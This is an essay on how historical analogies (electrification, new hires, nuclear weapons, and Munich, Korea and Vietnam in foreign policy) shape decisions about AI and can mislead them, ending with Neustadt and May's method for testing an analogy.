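# Choosing historical analogies for the spread of AI without misleading decision makers

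## What is a historical analogy, and what does it do in decisions about AI?

A historical analogy is an argument from a past case to a present or future one. For example, someone might notice that AI resembles electricity in certain ways, recall that factories took decades to profit from electricity, and infer that firms will take decades to profit from AI. Electrification is the source case here, and the spread of AI is the target case, to which the lesson is applied. Such comparisons are common in debates on AI policy. Ministers hear that AI is the new electricity, managers hear that AI agents are like new hires, and legislators hear that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

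The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the simple logical form of an argument from analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a rule that separates the good arguments of this form from the bad. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons and that they turn on an axis, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. The likenesses were real, but Reid had no reason to think that these features, rather than something else about the Earth, produce life.

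In *Analogy*, the cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines two cases as analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not the things related look alike. For a forecast, the relation that matters is cause and effect. Two cases share a structural likeness if a cause that produced the outcome in the source case could produce it again in the target case. A shared feature that plays no part in producing the outcome is a surface likeness and doesn't support a prediction, however striking it is.

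People also differ in how much they want an analogy to prove. Darwin compared natural selection with selection by breeders, and thought the comparison made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify testing it against the facts. Speakers on AI often begin by offering an analogy as a reason to investigate, and end by treating it as much stronger evidence. An official who hears AI compared with nuclear weapons has some reason to look into whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but has learned nothing about how likely that is.

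In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Matthijs Maas says that a metaphor implies a comparison between unlike things, while an analogy yields a prediction or an explanation. Someone who calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" is using a metaphor, and if they add that it will therefore never reason, they have begun to argue by analogy. Maas then uses the two words more or less interchangeably, because people seem to process them in similar ways. That is reasonable in a survey of how people talk, but forecasting requires the distinction because only the prediction can turn out false.

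Unlike an analogy, a legal precedent is binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a court must follow a higher court's earlier decision when the facts are the same in all relevant respects, even if it thinks that decision wrong. It can avoid doing so by identifying a relevant difference between the cases. When the facts are merely similar, the earlier decision is an analogy, and the court may choose whether to follow it. For example, in 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. Another declined to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because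 he could inspect the crane and knew about the defects. A government that reasons from electrification is in the same position as these later courts. It doesn't have to treat AI as earlier governments treated the power grid, and it has to identify the relevant differences itself.

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster chooses by a stated rule in order to use all their outcomes. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes how project planners use the whole distribution of results from comparable past projects to correct their own optimistic estimates of cost and time. A reference class of twenty technologies gives a forecaster a range of outcomes instead of the single one from electrification, and it includes disappointments that nobody would have thought to raise as analogies.

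### From capability to economic effect

Two people who argue about whether AI is "taking off" may have different events in mind. A laboratory trains a better language model, which changes what AI can do. A company builds a legal research tool on the model and starts selling it, which is release. A law firm starts to use the tool, which is adoption. Depth of use is the share of their research that the firm's lawyers do with the tool, which grows over the following years to a tenth and then perhaps half. There is an economic effect only if clients get cheaper or better advice as a result. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time, in both number of users and depth of use.

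The example of the law firm comes from a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, of work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates invention (new methods), innovation (products), adoption and diffusion, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives examples of how large the gaps between stages can be. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT users, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about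 12% in 2024, against 11% the year before. The majority figure measures adoption, and a reader who takes it as evidence of how doctors diagnose mistakes adoption for a later stage.

Even heavy use of AI may bring little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in litigation and scientific research, where rivals compete hard, AI may let every side produce more without leaving clients or the public better off. Old institutions can also delay the adoption of a technology for reasons unrelated to its quality. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

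One can accept all five stages without accepting their authors' thesis that AI will transform the economy over decades. Someone who expects a very fast transformation can argue that sufficiently capable AI will speed up the later stages by redesigning the firm's work as well as doing it. The disagreement is then about whether progress at one stage removes the obstacles at the next, a factual question that is clear only when the stages are separated.

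An analogy can also be accurate for one stage of a technology's spread and misleading for another. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computer prices to fall and connections to improve, and by the time they bought a computer they had often practised at work or at a friend's house. A new AI capability reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, over networks and devices they already have. The early internet is therefore a poor guide to the release of AI capabilities, though it may still be a good guide to how long people take to change their habits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* maintains that instant release makes AI feel as if it were spreading much faster, while the slow steps, such as changing habits, remain slow.

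### Uptake, pace and danger

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) puts advanced AI in the same category. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as software and websites, with limited supervision.

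As of December 2026, agents can finish long software tasks when a program can check the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that abilities useful for AI research are still improving and getting harder to measure. Agents are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

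A decision maker might turn to history to learn how firms will take up AI agents, how fast AI as a whole will spread, or how dangerous it is. An analogy that is useful for one of these questions may be useless for another. Electrification is a serious candidate for judging pace, since there too the technology worked long before most factories had reorganised around it. It is much less useful for judging danger, because engineers understood the current they were selling, and the current had no goals. Comparing an agent to a new hire helps with questions of uptake, because a manager has to decide what to delegate, how closely to check the work and when to extend more trust. But the pace of hiring is no evidence for how fast agents could spread, because a firm recruits people one at a time and can run a thousand copies of an agent within hours. Nuclear weapons offer lessons about danger and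 rivalry between states, but not about how quickly an insurance company will automate its claims.

So evidence that an analogy holds for one question does not show that it holds for another. Even if AI spread at exactly the same pace as electricity did, that would be no reason to think AI is as safe as electricity.

### How the choice of comparison shapes policy

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (autocomplete on steroids), how people stand in relation to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for, and what side effects it has. Electricity, the substitute for human labour and the nuclear weapon all fall under use, but Maas links electricity to concerns about inequality and effects across industries, the substitute for labour to concerns about retraining and compensation, and nuclear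 weapons to concerns about arms races and proliferation. Maas declines to rank the 55 analogies, arguing that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This seems right about metaphors but is too lenient towards forecasts, because someone who uses electrification to predict a date for AI can get the date wrong.

According to the review, comparisons influence policymaking at five stages, beginning well before any law. They affect innovation itself. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, describing the electric vehicle as a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested. In the Soviet Union, philosophers rejected the likeness between man and machine, and researchers there turned away from trying to build thinking machines. Comparisons also affect which scholars study a technology's impacts. Lawyers, for example, engaged more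 readily with software once they could compare code with legal text. Comparisons help to set the regulatory agenda, as when campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines won attention by focusing on the injuries, a tactic that later worked less well against "killer robots". While policy is being made, they draw attention to some problems and away from others. Early debates on nanotechnology, for instance, relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops.

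The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools containing compressed copies of their work. Some on the other side compared the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Under that analogy, training would fall outside copyright law or count as fair use.

A comparison can evidently shift people's opinions without determining them. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the virus version gave more weight to remedies modelled on public health, but most still favoured law and order, by a smaller majority than readers of the beast version.

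Of the internet analogies Maas discusses, "cyberspace" had the most tangible result. For over a decade the US military treated the internet and related systems as a space, and so as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and outer space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and influenced how international law came to apply to cyber operations. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, points out that another term, "information superhighway", implied nationally funded infrastructure under federal regulation, which would have suggested a larger role for civilian regulators. The case does not prove that the word "cyberspace" created the command, since the military had reasons to defend its networks whatever it called them, but the word did make cybersecurity look like the military's job.

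One comparison can also become the basis for another. In the mid-2000s, American courts hearing censorship cases about search engines tended to liken them to newspaper editorials. By 2023, the search engine had itself become a source case for chatbots. Maas observes that if a chatbot is like a search engine, its maker may have some protection under Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. If it is more like an author, its maker may be liable for every falsehood it produces.

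More recently, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) finds the same pattern across whole regulatory systems. It describes an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers fit AI into categories they already have. Those who see a general-purpose technology like electricity regulate its applications, as the European Union does when it sorts AI systems into tiers of risk by where people use them. Those who see critical infrastructure propose testing and certification like that for nuclear plants and aircraft, and those who see an industrial revolution subsidise chips. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and insists that this is a claim about function, not personhood. But the proposal still compares AI with states and enterprises, so it is hard to see how it escapes the trap rather than fitting AI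 into a broader category.

An analogy can affect which policies an official chooses. AI agents finish long software tasks, but most firms still use them little. An official who compares AI to electrification will attribute this gap to missing complementary changes, meaning the new skills, layouts and business processes that a technology needs before it raises productivity. That official will fund training, help small firms reorganise, and not worry if productivity stays flat for some years.

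Suppose instead that the official thinks of agents as new hires. The official would then conclude that firms hold back because they don't yet know whether they can trust agents with important work. To build that trust, the official would favor independent tests in place of references, a period of close supervision, and a clear rule on who pays when an agent makes a costly mistake. Since a new hire can also take somebody else's job, the official would include money for displaced workers in the same budget.

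An official who has nuclear weapons in mind takes no comfort from the low use, because few states have ever held such weapons and the danger never depended on the number of users. This official is alarmed by the first half of the observation, and so wants to inspect the developers, restrict who may obtain the most capable systems, and negotiate with rival states before the next release. To this official, the first official's programme to help small firms adopt agents looks like a subsidy for proliferation.

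## How have historical analogies misled policymakers, and why?

The best evidence on how analogies mislead officials comes from foreign policy, because governments have released the minutes and memoranda behind many old decisions about war. The historian Ernest May opened the subject with *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), a study of American decisions from the Second World War to Vietnam. He concluded that policymakers often act on what they believe history teaches but usually use history badly. They take the first analogy that comes to mind, don't look for a second, and seldom ask how the first might mislead them. For instance, American military planners had judged South Korea to be of little strategic value before North Korea invaded it in June 1950. But President Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where the democracies of the 1930s had let aggressors go unopposed, and he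 committed ground troops within a week. That may have been the right decision, but it owed more to these analogies than to any new assessment of South Korea's strategic value.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision makers learn most from events they lived through, especially early in their careers, and from events that had large consequences for them or their country. This would explain why the same few events keep coming up. Decision makers also pay more attention to what happened than to why it happened, and without knowing the cause of an outcome, they can't tell whether a new case resembles the old one structurally or only on the surface. When a policy ended in disaster, they tend to conclude that the opposite policy would have worked, and rarely ask whether it might have failed too.

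The Munich Conference of 1938 is the standard example. Britain and France agreed there that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the fortified border region of Czechoslovakia, after Hitler claimed that it was his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later German troops occupied the rest of the country. Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, writes that the democracies concluded that appeasement invites more aggression, that totalitarian states are never satisfied, and that only early resistance stops them. This lesson fits 1938 fairly well. Record thinks that the Czech army, with its fortifications and with British and French help, could probably have beaten a German invasion, and notes that leading German generals were contemplating Hitler's removal. But Hitler had very large ambitions, and he faced a well-armed neighbour while Germany was still weak. The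 general lesson left out those conditions, and people applied it to communist states as well as fascist ones.

### Khong's six tasks

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined one case in depth, the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send a large army to the South. He asked whether analogies shape policy or mainly help leaders justify it, and argued that leaders use them to think as well as to justify their decisions. Khong identified six tasks that analogies help leaders with: defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding a response, and then comparing the options by assessing each one's chance of success, morality and dangers.

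Officials in 1965 had three main source cases: Munich, the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In Korea, American troops saved the South but drew China into the fighting when they advanced far into the North. At Dien Bien Phu, the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, overran a French garrison and ended France's attempt to hold Vietnam. For each of Khong's tasks, the three cases pointed to different answers.

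| Task | Munich | Korea | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A totalitarian state is expanding | The communist North is attacking the South | A nationalist revolution is fighting a foreign army |
| Judge the stakes | A world war later | The credibility of American commitments in Asia | Vital to the Vietnamese, minor for the outside power |
| Suggest a response | Resist at once, by force if necessary | Send American troops and keep the war limited | Negotiate and leave |
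| Predict success | Good, if resistance comes early | The South survives after a costly war | Poor, even with a large modern army |
| Judge moral rightness | Giving way betrays the victim | Repelling an invasion is right | Doubtful, if the outside power is a coloniser |
| Warn of dangers | Delay makes the enemy stronger | China may enter the war | The army gets stuck and support at home collapses |

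An official who has decided that North Vietnam is doing what Germany did already has a view of the stakes, the remedy and the risk of waiting. This saves a lot of thought in a crisis, but a mistake about the situation carries over into every later judgement.

### The decisions on Vietnam

George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the first senior official to argue at length against the prevailing comparison of Vietnam to Korea. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he sent colleagues a long memorandum on 5 October 1964 that set out four options: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. In it he warned against relying on the Korean analogy. The United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, alongside troops from many other countries. South Korea had a stable government and a population willing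 to fight. That war began with an open invasion, whereas in South Vietnam the enemy infiltrated slowly, and much of the world regarded the conflict as an internal rebellion.

These were differences in the causes of success. A mandate brought allies, a working government could raise and lead an army, and a visible invasion gave the defenders a front line to hold. Even so, the memorandum had little effect. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, drafted a 42-page paper later that month, which did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. Officials did not formally discuss the two papers until 7 November.

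American bombing of North Vietnam began in earnest in early 1965, and the first marines landed in March. By June the commander in Vietnam, General Westmoreland, was asking for a much larger force. Ball then warned President Johnson, in a memorandum quoted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, that American troops would take heavy casualties in a war they were ill-equipped to fight, and that the country could not then stop short of complete success without humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than success.

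McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, examined the French analogy in a memorandum of 30 June, reproduced in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He compared the politics, military strength and domestic opinion in the two wars and concluded that "despite superficial similarities" they were not fundamentally analogous. France had been a colonial power trying to reimpose its rule, while the United States was answering a request from South Vietnamese governments. French opinion was deeply divided, and the National Assembly never allowed conscripts to serve in Indochina. In the United States, a Harris poll found that 62% of the public approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

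The memorandum's evidence is less reassuring than its conclusion. By its figures, France and its local allies had 470,000 men against 350,000 Viet Minh, or about 1.3 to one. The Americans and South Vietnamese had a better ratio, about 1.6 to one, with 320,000 men against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. But Bundy also noted that North Vietnam had a seasoned regular army of more than 300,000 men. If all of that army joined the fighting, the communist side would have nearly 500,000 men and would outnumber the Americans and South Vietnamese.

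Bundy also compared the end of one war with the beginning of another. Seven years of fighting had helped to exhaust the French, make the war unpopular at home and narrow France's options, so the absence of these problems in 1965 did not show that the Americans would avoid them. By August 1968 a majority of Americans polled by Gallup said that sending troops had been a mistake. In the memorandum, Bundy conceded two similarities that had plausibly contributed to the French defeat. Governments in Saigon still changed frequently, and South Vietnam would "quickly succumb" without outside support. The Americans were an invited ally rather than a coloniser, but this difference would protect them only if Vietnamese villagers and soldiers saw it too.

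Ball made his own proposal on 1 July. According to ADST, an association that records the history of American diplomacy, it opened by stating that the South Vietnamese were losing the war and that no number of foreign troops could assure victory. In *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, published by Teaching American History, Ball argued that a compromise before the United States committed substantial forces would bring short-term disadvantages but might avoid a long-term catastrophe. The secretary of defense, McNamara (1965), disagreed. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, he proposed adding enough military strength to prove to the Viet Cong that they could not win, together with a vigorous effort to start negotiations.

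The two sides met with Johnson on 21 July. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, which the presidential aide Jack Valenti took by hand, record how officials answered each comparison. Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid a direct confrontation, as they had with the French. General Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that they might, but said constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. McNamara thought that if they didn't fight in large units, the South Vietnamese army would have a chance to recover territory. He admitted that nobody knew what tactics the Viet Cong would use against 175,000 Americans.

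In the afternoon Ball turned to Korea and showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public support during that war. He expected rising casualties in Vietnam to increase the pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam, at the risk of bringing China into the war. Others used the Korean War to argue for sending troops. Johnson took Ball's objections seriously, and questioned whether Westerners could win a war in Asia and how anyone could fight alongside a government that changed every month. But he also worried that the United States would lose credibility if it broke the word of three presidents. When he asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, one of the Bundys replied that the cases were not analogous, because Korea had a status quo.

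Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said that staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war, and saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich". Valenti's notes record no reply to this one-sentence analogy, although the French analogy had received several pages of criticism. Nobody asked whether Hanoi had Hitler's ambitions, or whether South Vietnam had anything like the Czech army. Lodge himself had said earlier in the day that South Vietnam had no tradition of national government and that Washington shouldn't take the Saigon government seriously. If so, South Vietnam lacked one of the things that would have made resistance in 1938 promising.

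The officials had reasons to discount the French experience besides disliking what it implied. American forces had far more firepower, and Lodge pointed out that they could fight from the great seaports without depending on the roads. Ball's alternative was also unattractive, since he conceded that it would probably end in a communist takeover. But the officials put the burden of proof on Ball. McGeorge Bundy objected that withdrawal would be a radical switch that contradicted everything the administration had said and done, without evidence that it was needed. Nobody demanded equally good evidence that a larger army would succeed. On 28 July Johnson announced that American forces would rise from 75,000 to 125,000 almost immediately, with more to follow.

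### Did the analogies shape the decision?

Politicians may decide first and then look for a respectable precedent. Johnson told the press on 28 July that the country had learned from Munich how success feeds the appetite of aggressors, but a president would say that publicly whatever his real motive. Khong therefore relied heavily on private records and interviews with former officials. Lodge had no voters to persuade in the Cabinet Room, and Bundy would hardly have written a detailed rebuttal of the French analogy if everyone had considered such comparisons merely rhetorical. This evidence is useful but incomplete, since officials also have to justify themselves to colleagues.

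Khong also asked whether analogies could explain which form of intervention Johnson chose. Munich offered a reason to resist but no guidance on how much force to use. The Joint Chiefs favoured heavier bombing than Johnson would allow. Korea fits Johnson's middle course better, because it gave policymakers reason to think that American troops could save the South and that attacking the North too hard would bring in China. Ball cited the same risk when he opposed the bombing. He wrote in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that the United States had failed to measure China's threshold for intervention in Korea and did not know where it lay in Vietnam.

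The July debate may not have determined the outcome. On 17 July, four days before the meeting, Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance cabled McNamara in Saigon that Johnson's current intention was to proceed with a plan for 34 American battalions. The historian Fredrik Logevall argues in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2004) that the war was already under way by July, with combat troops on the offensive, the bombing months old, and Johnson feeling trapped. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, however, Johnson describes further long discussions with advisers at Camp David on 25 July. These discussions don't settle whether he was still undecided, because a president can consult widely after making up his mind. An analogy could still have influenced the choices of February and March, which narrowed the later ones.

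Domestic politics is a rival explanation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* attributes Johnson's conduct mainly to his passion for domestic legislation. A rent subsidy bill almost failed on 30 June, and the two houses of Congress were due to negotiate the voting rights and Medicare bills at the end of July. Losing South Vietnam might have provoked a backlash that endangered these bills, while openly mobilising for war might have diverted money and attention from them. Record likewise thinks fear of seeming soft on communism drove the decision as much as any other factor, and that Munich was perhaps the most important influence outside domestic politics.

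Both explanations predict a limited war, so it is hard to tell them apart by the outcome, but they account for different limits. Fear of another Chinese intervention is a good reason not to invade the North or bomb close to the Chinese border. It doesn't explain as well why Johnson also refused to call up the reserves, and the domestic explanation seems stronger for that decision.

The political scientist Gavan Duffy made a more general objection in *Give Structure Its Due* (2002). He accepts that an explanation of policy has to consider how officials interpret their circumstances, but criticises Khong for giving too much weight to the officials, as agents, and too little to structure. Structure means the conditions that limit what any official can do, such as institutions, alliances and existing commitments. Khong defended the book in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*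 (2002), which discusses the importance of showing how agents and structures form one another. Duffy called the defence "spirited" but renewed his criticism in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions* (2003).

The main question is whether different analogies would have led to a different policy in the same circumstances. Ball is the nearest thing to a test, since he worked in the same administration under the same pressures and reached the opposite conclusion. In an interview that Columbia University hosts, he traced his doubts partly to having worked with the French during the Dien Bien Phu crisis. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been the official responsible for East Asia when the Korean War began, and he supported intervention in 1965. Jervis would expect this pattern, but two people are a very small sample, and Ball also had reasons that required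 no analogy, such as the weakness of the government in Saigon.

The structural explanations also involve historical beliefs. Johnson feared for American credibility, and Rusk said at the July meeting that if the communists saw the United States abandon a commitment, there was no telling where they would stop. That expectation is hard to separate from the lesson of Munich. A reasonable reading is that domestic politics and past commitments made withdrawal very damaging for Johnson, while analogies made its foreign consequences look worse and helped set the limits of the war. It is much harder to argue that Johnson would have withdrawn if he and his advisers had not known about Munich.

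The Munich analogy had encouraged officials to fight too readily, but defeat in Vietnam gave them a new analogy, which encouraged some of them to set conditions that almost no war could meet. According to the Virginia Quarterly Review, Americans drew comparisons with Vietnam from the Angolan crisis of 1975 to the Persian Gulf crisis of 1987, often with contradictory lessons. In 1984 the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, set six tests for sending troops into combat, including a vital interest, clear objectives, reasonable assurance of public support and the use of force only as a last resort. Record observes that the Second World War is the only American war to have met all six. Critics used Munich to attack the last-resort test, because the democracies had waited too long to use force against Hitler.

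### How people pick a source case

Case studies can't easily show that an irrelevant resemblance influenced anyone, because officials can always cite a relevant one as well. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich addressed this problem in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981) by inventing a crisis. Students of international conflict read about a small democratic country threatened by an aggressive neighbour and recommended an American response, on a scale from giving no help to military intervention. All the students received the same relevant facts, but Gilovich gave some of them details reminiscent of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall.

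Students who read the Second World War details recommended more forceful intervention. Yet the two groups did not differ in how similar they judged the crisis to be to either war, which suggests that the cues affected them without their noticing. These cues were superficial, since the name of a hall can't influence whether an intervention will succeed. The experiment shows that asking people which analogy they are using may not reveal what has influenced them, though it does not show that such trivial cues would sway a cabinet that had months of intelligence reports.

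The opposite mistake is to miss a useful analogy because it looks different. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are laid with mines that a large force would set off, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

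The two problems share a causal structure, in which a force that is harmless along each path becomes powerful where the paths meet. About 10% of students found the solution without the story, about 30% after reading it, and about 75% when the experimenters suggested that the story might help. Most of the students could therefore apply the analogy, but fewer than half of those thought of it unprompted. In a follow-up, *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had students compare two stories with the same structure before they saw the puzzle. These students were more likely to find the solution, probably because comparing the stories made them notice the shared structure as well as the settings.

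Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus separated memory from judgement more directly in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993). Their participants read a set of stories and, some days later, new stories that resembled the old ones in different ways. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters and objects. But when the researchers asked which pairs would support a sound inference, they preferred pairs that shared a causal structure. So the first analogy that comes to mind is likely to be one with surface similarities, even for someone who would judge it poor on reflection. This fits May's complaint that policymakers tend to settle on an analogy before reflecting on it.

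People who accept the same historical analogy can still disagree about who corresponds to whom. In January 1991, as the American-led coalition began its attack on Iraq, Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak asked students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other participants in the Gulf War with those in the Second World War (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992). Some students matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself in the 1940s, while others chose Churchill and Britain. The students' matches were mostly consistent, so those who matched Bush with Churchill usually matched the United States with Britain. In a further experiment, the researchers changed which matches people preferred by giving them differently written accounts of the Second World War.

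The two matches have different implications. Britain declared war in 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland, while the United States stayed out of the fighting until Japan attacked it more than two years later. If a speaker says only that Saddam is Hitler, listeners may assume different roles for the United States while believing that they agree. The study measured how people completed the analogy but did not establish that the completed analogy caused anyone to support the war.

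People may also handle analogies better outside the laboratory. In *The In Vivo/In Vitro Approach to Cognition* (2001), Kevin Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette reported on the analogies that politicians and journalists used before Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence. Many came from fields unlike constitutional politics, including farming and family life, and they worked because the relations matched. This is some evidence against the idea that people notice only surface likeness. But someone writing a speech has time to search for a comparison that supports a known conclusion, whereas an official in a crisis still has to work out what to conclude.

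### Metaphors for AI in experiments

Experiments on AI metaphors give mixed results, and much of the work concerns how people feel about a product. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Pranav Khadpe, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI assistant, described as anything from a toddler to an experienced professional. Hidden human operators supplied the answers without knowing which description each participant had seen. Participants who expected less competence rated the assistant more favourably and were more willing to cooperate with it, although its performance was the same. In a separate study, descriptions that promised high competence made people more eager to try the system. A metaphor that attracts users may therefore disappoint them later, but the researchers did not test whether it would change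 opinions on regulation.

The best-known evidence that metaphors affect policy preferences is an experiment that compared crime to a beast or a virus, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), by Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers, reported four follow-up experiments that found no effect of the metaphor on which measures people preferred. The original researchers, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) with new experiments that did find one. They argued that opinions on crime had shifted in the meantime, so the measures participants chose from needed recalibrating. Because the effect depends so much on the choice of measures, it is a weak basis for predicting what happens when a minister calls AI a weapon or a tool.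 A minister's audience also hears competing metaphors, knows who is speaking and often has a settled opinion already.

### Analogies that helped

Many of these experiments used students who had nothing at stake, and the case studies overrepresent failures. Historians study wars and disasters to learn what went wrong, and few people write about an analogy that helped an official avoid trouble. No one can therefore use Munich, Korea and Vietnam to calculate how often analogies mislead. That calculation would require a sample of decisions chosen regardless of outcome, including those in which officials considered an analogy and dropped it.

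Ball's comparison with the French war is the obvious success among the Vietnam analogies. It drew attention to an enemy that could avoid battle, a weak local government and public support that might not last, all of which also troubled the Americans. Hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it could have in 1965, when policymakers could also point to Korea, where American troops had saved an Asian ally.

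In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an analogy had more influence on the outcome. Several of President Kennedy's advisers initially favoured a surprise air strike on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared this to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, with the United States in Japan's place. The comparison concerned how the world would judge a large country that attacked a small one without warning, not the military situations, which had little in common. The president had other reasons for caution, including that the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. He chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet government time to withdraw the missiles.

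## How can likeness and difference be tested?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies before relying on them. They took the comparison with Pearl Harbor seriously and dropped others, including the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Berlin blockade of 1948. Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt made the missile crisis the main success story of their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). They had noticed that officials facing a new problem usually began by asking what to do about it, and the book sets out short exercises that they hoped government staffs would adopt as routine. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises the exercises and urges military planners to adopt them.

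### Neustadt and May's procedure

The staff first sort their beliefs about the situation into known, unclear and presumed, from the standpoint of the person who has to decide. It helps to do this before anyone proposes an analogy, because an analogy can supply presumptions that look like facts. For example, an official who already has Munich in mind may presume that the other side's ambitions are unlimited.

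For each analogy someone then raises, the staff list the likenesses and differences between the two situations. May advised that a group that can't name at least three of each should keep talking. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* describes a version of the table with an extra column for what each likeness or difference implies. That column matters because a list can be accurate and still have no bearing on the decision.

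The staff also ask how the problem arose. They draw a timeline back to the earliest relevant event and fill it in by asking who, what, where, when and why. In 2002, many American officials were comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Donato thinks a proper history of Iraq's sectarian divisions would have helped them understand the country better.

Next, the advisers put odds on the presumptions the plan depends on. Two people who agree that something is a "strong possibility" may have very different chances in mind, and they find out only when they give numbers. Finally, the advisers ask what new fact would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after a public health professor who asked it at a 1976 meeting about swine flu.

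### Why counting likenesses fails

Counting the likenesses and differences in a two-column table is an unreliable test of an analogy, because an extra likeness can make the prediction worse. Some philosophers have defended roughly that approach. John Stuart Mill, for instance, held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did then. But freezing temperatures make life less likely, so the comparison gives more support to life on ancient Mars than to life there today.

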